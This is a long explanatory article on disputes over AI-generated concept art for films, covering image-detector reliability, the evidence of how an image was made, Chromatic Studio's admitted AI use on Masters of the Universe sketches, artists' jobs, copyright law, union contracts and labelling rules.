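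An AI image can still be recognizable after someone paints over it. Ha and colleagues collected 40 AI images that people had retouched and partly painted over, and both the detectors and the professional artists usually still identified them as AI. But the researchers could include only pictures whose makers had admitted using AI, and an artist who wanted to conceal its use might repaint much more.

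Detectors have more trouble when AI has filled in only one area. Many fill tools compress and rebuild the whole picture, which leaves faint traces even outside the filled area. In the 2026 study *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, researchers removed those traces by putting the original pixels back around the filled area. One detector's accuracy fell from 94% to 55%, and it caught only about 11% of the AI-filled pictures. Photoshop normally puts a generative fill on a separate layer and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, so a background repaired that way would probably be just as hard to detect.

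Detection gets even harder when a picture has been scanned or photographed from a print or screen. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, tested 17 detectors on photographs and AI-made imitations. They scanned some from printouts and photographed others from paper, a monitor or a projector screen. Sixteen of the 17 detectors then caught fewer AI images. The share caught by the most accurate detector overall fell from 94% to 64%, and another detector's share fell from 90% to 1%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general model tested for comparison, also mistook more real photographs for AI images, 23% compared with 7% before.

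People had similar trouble. Among participants who judged everyday scenes, the hit rate fell from 65% to 42%. In that group, 70% said they leaned toward calling an image AI when they couldn't decide.

Readers who photograph a page usually post the photo online, where the site shrinks and compresses it again. In *TextRich* (2026), a test using images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, both changes made the best detector perform worse, and JPEG compression had the largest effect. In the 2024 test, heavy JPEG compression lowered Hive's score by only about five percentage points, so the effect varies a lot between detectors. Even so, a "human" verdict on a phone photo of the Spider-Man page would be almost no evidence that a person made the art. An "AI" verdict would be useful evidence only if the detector had a low false alarm rate on similar photos of printed concept art.

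### Artgerm and his sketches

Artists can face accusations even when their pictures contain no obvious mistakes. Stanley "Artgerm" Lau, who is known for smooth, polished Marvel and DC covers, wrote on Instagram on January 12, 2026, that more and more young people were accusing him of using AI. He posted sketches alongside the finished versions of recent covers, including *Psylocke: Ninja* #1 and *Absolute Batman* #13, according to Bounding Into Comics' *Marvel, DC Cover Artist Artgerm Says "Increasing Number Of Young Audiences Accusing Me Of AI"*.

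In *Stanley "Artgerm" Lau Having To Prove He's Not A.I.*, Johnston gave a plausible reason for the accusations. People often use image generators to imitate Lau's style, so someone who has seen many of these images may mistake Lau's own work for another imitation.

The sketches support Lau but would not convince a determined skeptic, because a diffusion model can turn a sketch into a finished picture, or a finished picture into a sketch. His career is better evidence about the style, since his first cover for an American publisher came out in 2007, long before image generators could produce such work. His career cannot prove how he made a particular cover in 2025, but the only evidence against him in either article is the way his pictures look.

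Some online communities ask for more than sketches. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) looks at groups where people commission digital art. Accused artists there have shared layered files, videos of their process and livestreams. Some artists now keep archives of sketches and recordings in case anyone challenges them. One participant suggested watching the artist in person, to rule out tricks off camera. A live demonstration shows that an artist can work in a certain way, but not that they made an earlier picture that way.

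### Working files and signed records

A printed picture doesn't contain the best evidence of how it was made. A printer needs only a flat copy, which the press reproduces as tiny dots of ink. The layers, the editing history and any signed record are in a computer file, which McInnes or Marvel would have to provide.

A layered Photoshop file would probably reveal the most. If McInnes photobashed the street, the two taxis might be on separate layers, and hiding one would uncover the rest of the other. Generative fill also leaves a separate layer that stores the words the user typed. But artists often merge layers to keep a file manageable, which erases this evidence, so a flat file is not a sign of AI use. A layered file can mislead too, because someone can paste in an AI picture from another program or cut a finished image into layers afterward.

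The source photographs would help show where each layer's contents came from. If a stock photo contains the same taxis with the same reflections, the artist almost certainly used it. The license gives a date and usually a picture number, which lets others find the original and check whether the agency labels it as AI-made. If StingRe's guess is right, a preview should show a watermark between the taxis. Still, real photographs would not rule out generative fill, and a stock agency may have mislabeled an AI picture.

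Photoshop can also keep a log of the user's actions, either inside the image file or in a separate text file. At its most detailed setting, the log could show whether someone ran content-aware fill or generative fill, and when. The user has to turn the log on in advance, and many never do. The History panel is no substitute, because it empties when the file closes. The log covers only work in Photoshop, so a street made in an image generator might appear as a single "paste". Anyone can also edit a log saved as a text file.

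Content Credentials are harder to forge. They follow a standard from an industry group whose founders include Adobe and Microsoft. When an artist exports a picture with the feature on, the program lists the source images and the kinds of edits it recorded, including any use of its AI tools. It then computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image, and signs the list and the hash with a secret key. Other software can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether anyone has changed the picture since.

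A record with a valid signature can still be incomplete. An artist could take a screenshot of an AI image, paste it into a new file and export that with valid credentials, which would show only that the artist had added an image of unknown origin. A record can also overstate the role of AI, because an entry for an AI tool may mean that it made a whole street or erased one speck of dust. Missing credentials prove nothing, because many artists never turn them on and many websites remove them. Thakur and colleagues make the same point about reposted and edited images. Some systems add an invisible watermark, which may survive printing and can link the picture to a record stored online.

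Dated versions that McInnes sent to Marvel during production might be more convincing than anything the artist could publish now, because Marvel would have had copies before the accusation. A series of versions showing the work develop from rough photographs to the finished street would be hard to fake afterward, especially if the taxis merged from one version to the next. No such files are known to be public.

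## Masters of the Universe: a design studio confirms using AI

In late August 2026, Chromatic Studio, an outside design company that had worked on *Masters of the Universe*, confirmed on Instagram that it uses AI. It was answering a question about its costume sketches for King Randor, ruler of the city of Eternos and father of the film's hero, Prince Adam. Scott McInnes's use of AI, by contrast, remains an allegation based mostly on the look of one picture.

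### The sketches and the answer

On August 23, eleven weeks after the film's release, an X user complained of "yet another AI generated image" that would "end up in the artbook". Chromatic had posted the sketches on its Instagram account. When somebody asked whether it had made them with AI, the studio replied, "Yes, we use AI as a tool when it speeds production up." It added, "The design work is ours." Foley reported the exchange in Creative Bloq on August 25 but did not say whether the reply came before or after the X post.

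Chromatic was asked about these particular images, and its answer began with "yes", though the rest describes the studio's general practice. Chromatic probably used AI on at least some of the Randor sketches, because a company that had drawn them entirely by hand would have had every reason to say so. The admission is also believable because it could only hurt the studio.

But "as a tool" can cover almost any use of AI. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, a 2025 study of Chinese digital painters, asked artists at which stages they had used AI. Its examples included ideation, early references, sketching, composition, rendering, post-processing and generating the image outright. An artist who had only looked at a few AI pictures for inspiration and one who had generated the whole figure could both say they used AI "as a tool".

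One commenter called the sketches "AI slop" and wrote that "the guy who overpainted this clearly did not enjoy this". The commenter was guessing that someone had painted by hand over an AI-generated image, since Chromatic had not described its process. The same person called it disappointing that a good outsourcing studio would work this way, so the complaint was at least partly about the method.

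Foley's article has no comment from Amazon MGM, Mattel or the director, Travis Knight, and does not mention asking them for one. No response from any of them had surfaced by early December 2026.

McInnes also has a credit on *Masters of the Universe*, but nothing links that work to AI or to Chromatic.

### What the sketches were for

Foley describes the pictures as costume exploration sketches, which suggests that Chromatic was trying out ideas rather than drawing a finished costume for a workshop to sew. It is unclear who hired the studio. The film's costume designer, Richard Sale, is the obvious candidate, but the sketches' subject is weak evidence of who ordered them. A concept designer who worked on *Aquaman* wrote in Muddy Colors' *Exploring the (Many) Costume Designs of Aquaman* (2018) that the roles of production designer and costume designer increasingly blur on such films. On *Suicide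 Squad*, the production designer sent the same artist, who had started on environments, to work with the costume team.

Nobody has shown that the sketches influenced the costume that James Purefoy wears as Randor. Journalists who visited the set in England in May 2025 interviewed Sale at length, but their reports mention neither Chromatic nor Randor's costume. They do show how much a design could change before filming. *Inside the 'Masters of the Universe' Set Visit at Elstree* (Parks, 2026) reports that the team went through about eighty variations of He-Man's trousers before settling on a leather gladiator skirt. The team fixed the costume's final shape only a week before the actor, Nicholas Galitzine, was due to wear it, because training kept changing his body.

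If Randor's costume developed in the same way, one set of early sketches may have left little trace in it, though a good early idea can also survive almost intact. Comparing the sketches with the film would be of limited help, because Knight told his designers to go back to the toys, the comics and the cartoon whenever they were unsure. Two artists working from the same 1980s version of the king could independently design similar costumes.

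The sketches are probably older than the dispute makes them seem. Parks visited the production designer, Guy Hendrix Dyas, on the 66th day of shooting, so filming had started by about February 2025. Sketches meant to help design a costume would most likely date from 2024 or early 2025, when image generators made more mistakes for artists to repaint.

Mattel and Amazon may well have approved the final costume. Steven Morris, the film's property master, told Parks that his department submitted each finished design for clearance, with "everybody from Mattel to Amazon" involved. Dyas also needed approval from Knight and Mattel, according to SlashFilm's *This Masters Of The Universe Vehicle Was A Toy Nightmare For Mattel*. But both men were describing their own departments, and a company can approve a costume's look without knowing how someone made the first sketches.

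The art book had not come out when the X user made the prediction about it. *Masters of the Universe: The Art of the Film*, by Dan Jolin with a foreword by Knight, costs $60 and comes from Mattel's own imprint. Massive Bookshop's *Masters of the Universe* listing gives the release date as September 22, a month after the post. The book was apparently on sale by late November, because SlashFilm's *Holiday Gift Guide 2026* (2026) included it without the future date it gave for unreleased titles.

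It is still unclear whether the book includes the Randor sketches. The publisher's description at Books-A-Million lists material on the costumes of Prince Adam, Teela "and their allies", along with testimony from costume designers and concept artists. Randor, the king of Eternos, could easily be among those allies. Someone with the book could settle the matter by comparing it with Chromatic's Instagram page.

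### Painting over an AI image

Chromatic has not published its method. An artist who overpaints an AI image of a costume would typically work like this:

1. The artist reads the brief, collects reference pictures and gives the image generator a written description, a rough sketch or both.
2. The generator returns a batch of pictures. The artist throws most of them away and keeps one, or cuts the cloak out of one picture and the breastplate out of another.
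3. The artist opens the result in Photoshop and paints corrections on new layers above it. A strap may lead nowhere, or a buckle may have melted into the belt.
4. The artist changes the design itself, perhaps by giving the king a plainer crown or adding an emblem from the old cartoon.
5. Finally, the artist repaints the light and the edges so that the new parts match the old ones, and exports a flat picture for the client.

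The artist's share of the design depends heavily on the first step. If the artist starts from a sketch and tells the software to stay close to it, the artist determines the outline, pose and balance between cloth and armor, and the model mainly supplies surfaces. If the artist starts from a text prompt such as "aging warrior king in ornate armor", the model generates nearly everything and the artist edits it. Chromatic's claim that the design work is its own would be quite strong in the first case and rather weak in the second.

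Even in the second case, the artist decides what to ask for, which picture to keep and when to stop. Costume designers also make many of their decisions by choosing between drawings, including other people's, and this still counts as designing. The parts the artist leaves unchanged are harder to judge. An engraved collar may survive because the artist considered it and liked it, or because it looked fine and the deadline was close, and the finished sketch looks the same either way. The distinction also bears on who, if anyone, owns an overpainted image.

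Artists in this trade have long painted over an existing base. An artist who posts on the portfolio site ArtStation as avillanueva designed a king's costume by sketching ideas in Photoshop, modeling the whole figure in the 3D program ZBrush and then painting over the model by hand. For a villain in *Ghostbusters: Frozen Empire*, an artist in the art department of the effects company Framestore also combined a 3D figure with painting and photobashing, as opgenhaffen explains in *Ghostbusters*. opgenhaffen describes this as a quick way to present ideas early, which is similar to Chromatic's reason for using AI.

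However, a 3D model and an AI image are different bases for overpainting. An artist who has modeled a costume has had to decide where each plate sits, and can turn the figure around to show the back. An AI image usually shows one side of a costume whose other sides haven't been designed. Before anyone can build the costume, someone has to work out how it closes and how the actor gets into it, and that person may not be the artist who overpainted the front.

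Some artists have to build on AI images that clients give them, according to *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026), a survey by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. One 3D artist who avoids image generators wrote of having to "springboard off" such images. The client then makes the first design choices, and the artist repairs the result. The Instagram commenter seems to have imagined something similar, but there is no evidence that anyone at Chromatic worked this way.

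### Speed and discovery

Chromatic defended using AI on the grounds of speed, and Foley accepts that this argument has some force for exploratory work. Eighty versions of one skirt is a lot of drawing. If software can quickly show a director dozens of bad ideas, the artist has more time to develop a good one.

The objection is that artists often find a good idea while drawing bad ones. Constantine Sekeris, who posted designs from an earlier, unmade *Masters of the Universe*, gives an example in *Stratos "Young" Masters of the Universe*. Stratos is a flying character with wings on his arms. The team began with rough sketches and colors that would recall the cartoon "at a squint", then had to decide how the wings worked and whether they were part of his body or a machine. An image generator can produce a handsome Stratos without anyone considering how his wings work.

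Sale's team had a similar experience with Man-at-Arms, who wears orange armor in the cartoon. Sale wondered what metal could be that color and chose copper, which can tarnish and so give the armor a history, according to Black Girl Nerds' *The Hidden Details Behind the Costumes of 'Masters of the Universe'*. But Sale got the idea from an existing picture, and could have asked the same question about an AI image. Discovery also happens in the workshop. Morris told Parks that one of his makers built the character's blast rifle without a formal design brief, adding layers of detail as it grew.

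The loss is real, but it depends on what people do with the time they save. Chromatic's artists may improve the design if they use that time to work out the back of the costume, but if the client just expects the sketches sooner, they lose the thinking they would have done while drawing. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 33% of artists said that clients or employers now expected faster work because of AI, while 65% had noticed no change. That is less pressure than one might expect, although hardly anyone reported being given more time.

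### Working drawings on public display

Foley's other point in favor of AI is that concept art does not appear in the film, so a director choosing between two cloaks has little reason to care how the artist painted them. Foley thinks this argument fails now that the public sees so much concept art, which viewers used to admire for the skill behind it. Foley asks what viewers are supposed to admire if AI did much of the work, and suggests, "The idea itself, I guess."

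Chromatic is an awkward example for the defense because it published the sketches itself. Design studios post work on Instagram partly to attract clients, and viewers would naturally take the sketches as samples of what the studio's artists can do. The sketches could have served the production well and still misled Instagram viewers about how the studio made them.

The film's publicity had also encouraged people to expect work done by hand. SlashFilm's reporter thought Dyas's sketchbook of detailed pencil drawings was the highlight of the set visit. Morris praised a colleague who had shaped one villain's scythe with "no digital, no computer, no CAD work involved". Neither was talking about Chromatic, and a large production can use both pencil drawings and AI. But a fan who read those interviews in June had some reason to feel misled in August.

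Foley suggests that studios may have to stop showing their preparatory work so proudly if they insist on using AI. That would avoid arguments like this one, but the public would also see less of the concept art that people made by hand, which would be a considerable loss. Saying plainly how each picture was made would do less harm. Chromatic would then not have been asked about AI, though it would probably still have received the comments.

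### Control and consent

Joe and Anthony Russo, the directors of *Avengers: Doomsday*, told The Hollywood Reporter that AI is potentially valuable but is "the kind of tool that artists always have to remain in control of". The Direct, which quoted them, found no sign that they had used it on their own film. Chromatic made the same argument more briefly when it said "The design work is ours", meaning that if a person makes the decisions, it matters little whether the tool is a brush or a diffusion model.

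Better control over the output does not resolve the objection to training on artists' work without permission, which had already come up over *Secret Invasion*. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues about trying Midjourney and another generator, NightCafe, while both were in testing, and quitting both after learning how their training pictures had been obtained.

Rob Bredow, the chief creative officer of Industrial Light & Magic, appears to accept the point. In a TED Talk that The Direct quoted, he said filmmakers should use AI only with "full access and the rights to the training data" and the talent's permission. This condition is much stricter than the Russos' and would be hard for most popular image generators to meet.

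One way to meet it is to train a model on the artist's own work. HaZ Dulull, an independent game developer in London, insisted on a model "trained exclusively on my assets" when an AI company turned his game *Astro Burn* into ten short animated episodes, according to Creative Bloq's *This indie dev found a use for AI*. But a few hundred drawings from one small game are hardly enough to train a model to animate movement, so the company probably adapted a larger model already trained on other material. If so, Dulull's consent covered only the last stage of the training.

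Chromatic did not name its software, so it is impossible to say how serious the objection is in its case. If the studio had trained a model on its own archive, saying so would have been a good answer to its critics. Chromatic made no such claim, which is a weak reason to suspect that it used an ordinary commercial generator.

### Cost and jobs

A production that gets its sketches faster can pay for fewer weeks of an artist's time. Defenders of AI reply that cheaper exploration might lead a director to order more of it, or let a small film afford concept art for the first time. Dulull's episodes illustrate the second possibility. A writer-director made each one in about a week, and Dulull said a traditional production would have needed far more money and months of work. For an expensive studio film that would hire concept artists anyway, saving their time is more likely to mean hiring fewer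 of them. Fans suspected this when Marvel laid off most of its visual development team, though the evidence pointed to other causes.

Predictions of large job losses go back several years. In January 2024, Animation Magazine (2024) reported a forecast, based on a survey of entertainment executives, that AI would affect about 21.4% of jobs in film, television and animation by 2026. The Animation Guild, a Hollywood union, had helped commission the survey. Games industry executives named concept art and visual development among the work most at risk in their industry, according to Creative Bloq. These executives influenced hiring, so their expectations deserved attention, but they were guessing about tools that had barely reached their companies.

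The survey by Jiang and colleagues comes closest to providing recent evidence about the artists themselves. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the researchers surveyed 378 professional visual artists, checking the portfolios or other credentials of those they recruited online. Respondents included concept artists, illustrators, tattoo artists and graphic designers, but the paper does not report separate figures for each trade.

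About 88% of respondents said they never used image generators in their work, and 99% disliked generative AI. This seems to contradict Foley's suggestion that AI may already be widespread in concept art. But the researchers recruited largely through the first author's contacts and social media, and told people the survey was about the effects of AI on their workplaces, which they acknowledge could attract artists with strong negative views. Artists also have a professional reason to hide their use of AI. A scientific illustrator and concept artist in the survey called being caught with AI art "a death sentence", because art directors would immediately blacklist the artist. The true share of users is probably higher than 12%, but the survey doesn't show by how much.

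Employers and clients were more divided over AI than the artists were. Roughly a third of respondents said their superiors or clients encouraged it, a third said they discouraged it, and the rest reported neither. Those discouraged from using AI were mostly freelancers or people who dealt directly with clients, while encouragement tended to come from companies with regular employees. Film concept artists often move between freelance and staff work, so they might have to avoid AI on one job and use it on the next.

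Of those who answered, 90% thought AI had reduced their opportunities to earn, 75% thought it had made their jobs or clientele less secure, and 54% said it had lowered their income. One art director and concept artist had lost a job, and a costume designer was planning to leave the field for a PhD. These figures measure what artists believed AI had done to their careers, and artists who lose a client rarely learn the real reason.

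Games companies also employ many concept artists. The Game Developers Conference surveys the games industry every year, and in 2026, 52% of respondents thought generative AI was harming the industry, up from 18% two years earlier. Among visual artists the figure was 64%, according to *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026). Only 36% of all respondents used AI tools. 80 Level reported that the share was 30% at game studios and 58% at companies that handle publishing, marketing and support. Those tools include chatbots that write emails, so even the 30% figure is a poor measure of how many people use AI to make pictures. In the previous two years, 28% of respondents had lost a job, but games companies had been cutting staff for reasons unrelated to AI.

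Adobe was more optimistic in *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026), which combined a survey of 1,433 creative professionals and other creators with two sets of American job advertisements collected six months apart. Advertisements for creative professionals had increased, and Adobe described the change as "redistribution rather than replacement". Adobe sells both Photoshop and an image generator, so it has an interest in that result. Job advertisements are also a poor measure of film concept art, where much of the work goes to freelancers, and six months is a short time to detect a trend.

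An economic study using Gallup's workforce surveys and federal labor data is harder to dismiss. It found little evidence so far that generative AI had broadly reduced artists' earnings, according to Christos Makridis's summary for Gallup, *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*. That finding is hard to reconcile with the Carnegie Mellon survey, in which 54% said their income had fallen.

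Both findings could be right. The study covers artistic occupations as a whole, including musicians and producers, and concept artists are too small a group to move the average. It also ranks occupations by a 2024 exposure index that considers, among other things, which tasks a large language model could help with, according to Fox Business' *How AI exposure is reshaping jobs in creative fields*. Composers score about 0.7, special effects artists and animators 0.54, and art directors about 0.5. An index built around language models may underestimate the threat image generators pose to someone who paints costumes for a living. Average earnings can also stay steady when the worst-paid artists leave the profession, as the costume designer in the survey was preparing to do.

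## Copyright, contracts and labelling

StingRe, a Reddit user who claimed without confirmation to have designed the Spider-Man art book, defended it partly by arguing that nobody legally owns anything made by AI and that artists' contracts require "your wholly original work". In the United States, the ownership claim is roughly right for pictures generated entirely from a prompt, but wrong for many that mix AI with handwork. The contract clause is plausible, though it would also rule out the unlicensed use of stock photos. A fan on X thought it should be illegal to sell an art book with AI pictures. As of December 2026, neither the EU nor California clearly requires an AI label on a printed art book. The rules on AI matter to "Big City, Little Spider" only if Scott McInnes, whom the book credits, used AI, which is still an allegation.

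### Human authorship in US law

Owning an image usually means owning its copyright, the right to stop other people from copying it. US law gives copyright only to human authors. *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) explains how the U.S. Copyright Office applies this rule to AI. Copyright covers AI output only where a person has determined enough of its expressive elements. A person can do that by creatively arranging or changing the output, or by feeding in their own work so that it remains visible in the result. Writing a prompt is not enough. An artist who uses AI as an aid, or includes AI material in a larger human work, keeps the copyright in the human-made parts.

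The US Copyright Office used a picture of a cat in a robe to show why prompts don't give users enough control over an image. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the software included what the prompt asked for, but the prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, coloring, pose or expression. The picture also contained a human hand that nobody had requested.

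The best-known court case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. In 2018, computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture of train tracks running into a tunnel of plants, and named his AI system as its creator. The US Copyright Office refused. *Supreme Court Declines to Hear AI Image Copyright Case* (PetaPixel, 2026) recounts that a federal judge upheld the refusal in 2023, calling human authorship a "bedrock requirement of copyright", and that an appeals court agreed in 2025. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case on March 2, 2026.

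The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, which left the lower ruling in place but decided nothing about the law. PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted* was therefore wrong to report that the Court had affirmed the Copyright Office's position. Thaler also insisted that the machine had made the picture on its own, so the case settles little for artists who use AI as a tool and claim authorship.

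*Allen v. Perlmutter* involves that kind of artist. Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney, using more than 600 prompts, and it won first place at the Colorado State Fair. He sued when the Copyright Office refused to register it. *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* (Brooks, 2026) summarizes both sides. Allen compares Midjourney to a camera. The Office replies that prompts are only ideas or instructions, that the software determines the final expression, and that hard work does not establish authorship. It adds that Allen could have registered just the edits he made afterward.

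The camera comparison has some merit. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had posed him and arranged the clothes, background and light. Photographers don't design every detail of a landscape either. But a photographer can see what the camera is pointing at, whereas the same prompt can produce a different picture each time. That difference shrinks as image generators give users more control, so a ruling about a picture from 2022 may not apply well to newer tools.

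The government filed its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) on January 16 and also asked for a ruling without a trial. *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) reported that the case was still pending on November 25. A win for Allen would make StingRe's claim doubtful even for images made from prompts, though the government could appeal.

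### A painted figure on an AI background

Suppose an artist paints Spider-Man by hand, has an image generator produce a New York street from a prompt, and puts the figure on top. The artist then repaints the nearest rooftop. Under the Office's rules, copyright would cover some parts of this picture and not others:

| Part of the picture | Who determined it | US copyright |
|---|---|---|
| The painted figure | The artist | Yes |
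| The street as generated | The software | No |
| The repainted rooftop | The artist | Yes, in what the artist added |
| The figure's placement in the street | The artist | Yes, if it is creative enough, but only in the combination |
| Spider-Man as a character | Earlier comics artists and writers | Yes, through the older copyright in the comics |

Anyone could cut the street out of this picture and print it on a T-shirt without infringing copyright, but they could not do the same with the figure. If the artist had drawn the street and asked the software to render it, copyright would also cover whatever remained visible of the drawing. If the artist had painted or photobashed the whole street and used generative fill just between two taxis, only that strip of asphalt and bodywork would be unprotected.

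The Copyright Office once registered a comic book before learning that it contained AI images, then issued a new registration that covered the story and layout but not the images. In 2025 the creator of Invoke, an image generator, persuaded the Office that one AI-generated picture contained enough human authorship to register. PC Gamer, which describes both cases, says the system relies more or less on applicants' honesty, because it is hard to prove that AI made an image.

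The same reasoning would apply to the costume sketches for *Masters of the Universe* if Chromatic Studio made them by overpainting AI images, which it has not said it did. The more of a sketch an artist made, the more of it copyright would cover. Chromatic could sincerely say "The design work is ours" and still have no right to stop someone from copying an engraved collar that the software had produced.

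A company usually owns any copyright in concept art. Perkins Coie's *Why Studios Training AI on Artist Work Has Risks* notes that many artists are "work-for-hire", meaning US law treats the company that employs or commissions them as the author. But hiring an artist does not turn the output of a prompt into human work, so the company gets only the copyright the artist would otherwise have had.

According to Brooks, a company without copyright in its material may be unable to stop competitors from copying it, license it reliably, or get full value for it in a sale. These losses could be serious for a new villain that the studio hopes to use on merchandise, but they are negligible for one street in the background of an art book. Marvel would still have copyright in the book's text, in its other pictures and in the way it selected and arranged them.

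### British law

British artists and studios work on many Hollywood films. Unlike US law, Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects computer-generated works that have no human author. It treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for the work as its author, and the copyright lasts for 50 years. An artist's company might therefore own an AI background in Britain that nobody owns in America.

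Even under the rule, a picture must be original, and courts judge originality by the author's own creative choices, which are hard to find in a work that by definition has no human author. It is also unclear who makes the "arrangements" for an AI image. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games*, a 2006 case about a pool video game, the judge held that the game's designer, not the player, was the author of the images on the screen. A court could treat the person who types a prompt like the designer or like the player. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation that included the option of abolishing the rule.

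Pictures that mix AI output with human painting are simpler, because the painted figure has a human author in either country. But a British freelancer keeps the copyright in commissioned work unless they sign it over in writing, so the contract is especially important to the studio.

### What "wholly original" promises

None of the contracts between Marvel and the film's artists are public, so the only source for the wording is StingRe, whom Gizmodo quoted. The wording is believable because commissioned artists routinely sign a similar warranty, a promise that they made the work themselves, without copying it, and that the client can use it without infringing anyone's rights. A warranty often comes with an indemnity, which requires the artist to cover the client's losses if the promise proves false.

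A generated background would probably break a promise that the work is "wholly" the artist's own, since software made part of it. The artist could argue that choosing and editing the buildings made them original, much as Allen argues about his prompts. A contract that mentioned generative AI would settle the question, but StingRe did not say whether Marvel's mentions it.

Read literally, the phrase would also exclude a stock photo the artist had paid for, because somebody else took it. Studios can hardly mean that, since they have asked for photoreal concept art for twenty years. A contract can also make an exception for licensed or approved material. Using an unlicensed photo is worse, because it breaks both the promise of originality and the promise not to infringe, and the photo's owner can sue.

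StingRe's theory that the artist removed a watermark from between the taxis would clear them of using AI, but it would leave them open to a claim of copyright infringement if they never bought a license for the photo. US law also sets damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation for knowingly removing copyright information to conceal an infringement. Nobody has shown that McInnes did any of this. An artist can also try out a preview and buy the photo once the director likes the picture, though the license would have to cover a book for sale as well as the film.

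StingRe said that whatever had happened was "on the artist", but Marvel could be legally liable too. A photographer who found their picture in the book could sue Marvel directly, because a publisher can infringe copyright without knowing it. Marvel could then try to recover the money from the artist, but few freelancers could pay for a lawsuit and a reprint, so an indemnity from one of them offers limited protection. This is why film companies buy insurance against such claims. When a production hires an artist through a design company such as Chromatic, it would normally want the indemnity from the company, which has more to lose.

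When an artist uses an AI-generated background, there is usually no photographer to complain. Marvel would have paid for a copyright it did not receive, but it would struggle to calculate the loss. It would be more likely to stop hiring the artist than to sue.

### Studio rules and the union agreement

Neither Disney nor Marvel is known to have published its rules on AI for concept artists. In 2025, Netflix published guidance asking its production partners to report any planned use of generative AI. Netflix treats mood boards and reference images as fairly low risk if the partners follow its rules on copying and data security. If StingRe is right, Marvel may be stricter, at least about what it prints in a book.

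American film illustrators belong to the Art Directors Guild, a local branch of IATSE, the union for film and stage crews. IATSE negotiated their main union agreement, the *2024 Producer-IATSE Basic Agreement* (2024), with AMPTP, the studios' bargaining body. It lets a producer require employees to use any AI system or its output. An employee can ask to discuss the decision, but only if the production schedule leaves time. StingRe said that using AI "isn't a mandate from the company", but a producer could make it mandatory on a film under this agreement.

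The producer can also forbid AI. It can require artists to get its consent before using an AI system, and it can reject the output, including when AI might weaken the copyright. Artists must follow the producer's AI policies. The producer must give these policies to the artists, and must also give the union any that are in writing.

The agreement also requires the producer to pay for an employee's defense and cover the liability if someone sues over AI output the employee made on the job. This applies only if the employee disclosed the use of AI and followed the policies, and it does not cover gross negligence or willful misconduct. An employed illustrator who meets these conditions is therefore safer than a freelancer who has signed an indemnity.

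Several illustrators and designers opposed these terms before the ratification vote in July 2024, according to TheWrap's *These IATSE Artists Are Voting 'No' on Their Next Contract*. They wanted the right to refuse AI, which film and television writers had won the year before. The agreement does bar producers from making employees hand over their prompts in a way that displaces other covered workers. Phil Saunders, who designed Iron Man suits for Marvel Studios, thought that clause was unenforceable. The guild has no minimum staffing rule, so it cannot object when a film hires two illustrators for three weeks instead of ten for three months.

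Saunders also feared that producers would use AI to design a film before hiring an art department. Citing discussions during the negotiations, a union insider told TheWrap that only guild members could operate an AI system for concept design on a covered production. Saunders replied that "if it's not in the language, it doesn't exist." The agreement's text partly supports him, because it keeps employees assigned to use AI covered but does not clearly bar anyone else from using it.

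A practice close to the one Saunders described has since become respectable. In June 2026 Martin Scorsese, an adviser to the AI company Black Forest Labs, said he was using its software for storyboards, to show his production designer and others what he had in mind. TheWrap's *Martin Scorsese Slammed by Art Directors Guild for AI Support* (2026) reports that the guild called his support "a betrayal of the collaborative nature of cinema". The guild also said that AI companies had probably taken their training pictures without consent. However, its members work under an agreement that lets a producer order them to use such software.

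The agreement runs until July 31, 2027. On October 26, 2026, IATSE (2026) announced that it had appointed Jillian Arnold as its first Labor & Technology Intelligence Officer, to study how new technology affects its members' jobs. The unions for writers, actors and directors had already negotiated new AI terms that year. Mondaq's *AI Stays At Center Stage At Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* reports that the writers' deal requires companies to notify the union in writing when they license scripts to train commercial AI systems open to the public. The 2024 agreement has no equivalent requirement for illustrators' drawings.

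The agreement may not have applied to McInnes. It covers employees, including people hired for a single film, but not outside companies or independent contractors. *Spider-Man: Brand New Day* was also filmed mainly in Britain, and none of the reports says where McInnes worked or on what terms.

### Whether a printed book needs a label

No US federal law requires a publisher to label AI art in a book. A ban on selling such books, which the fan on X wanted, would probably violate the First Amendment. The closest laws are the EU's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act, which are both about disclosure.

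Article 50 of the AI Act took effect on August 2, 2026, sixteen days before the Spider-Man book went on sale in the United States. It requires companies that provide image generators, such as Adobe and Midjourney, to put a machine-readable mark in the output. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*. A mark in a file's metadata disappears when someone prints the picture. Images in circulation before August 2 do not need a mark, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

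People who use AI professionally have a separate duty to tell viewers about deep fakes. The act defines a deep fake as AI content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools, so a hidden mark is not enough.

AI-made concept art is unlikely to count as a deep fake under the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), adopted on July 20, even if it shows a real place, as a picture of New York taxis does. The Commission says that content may not count as a deep fake if its audience does not expect it to be authentic, and gives AI-made background scenes in ordinary film production as an example. Readers of a superhero art book know that they are not looking at photographs of real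 events. The Commission also excludes pictures that defy the laws of physics, such as a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower.

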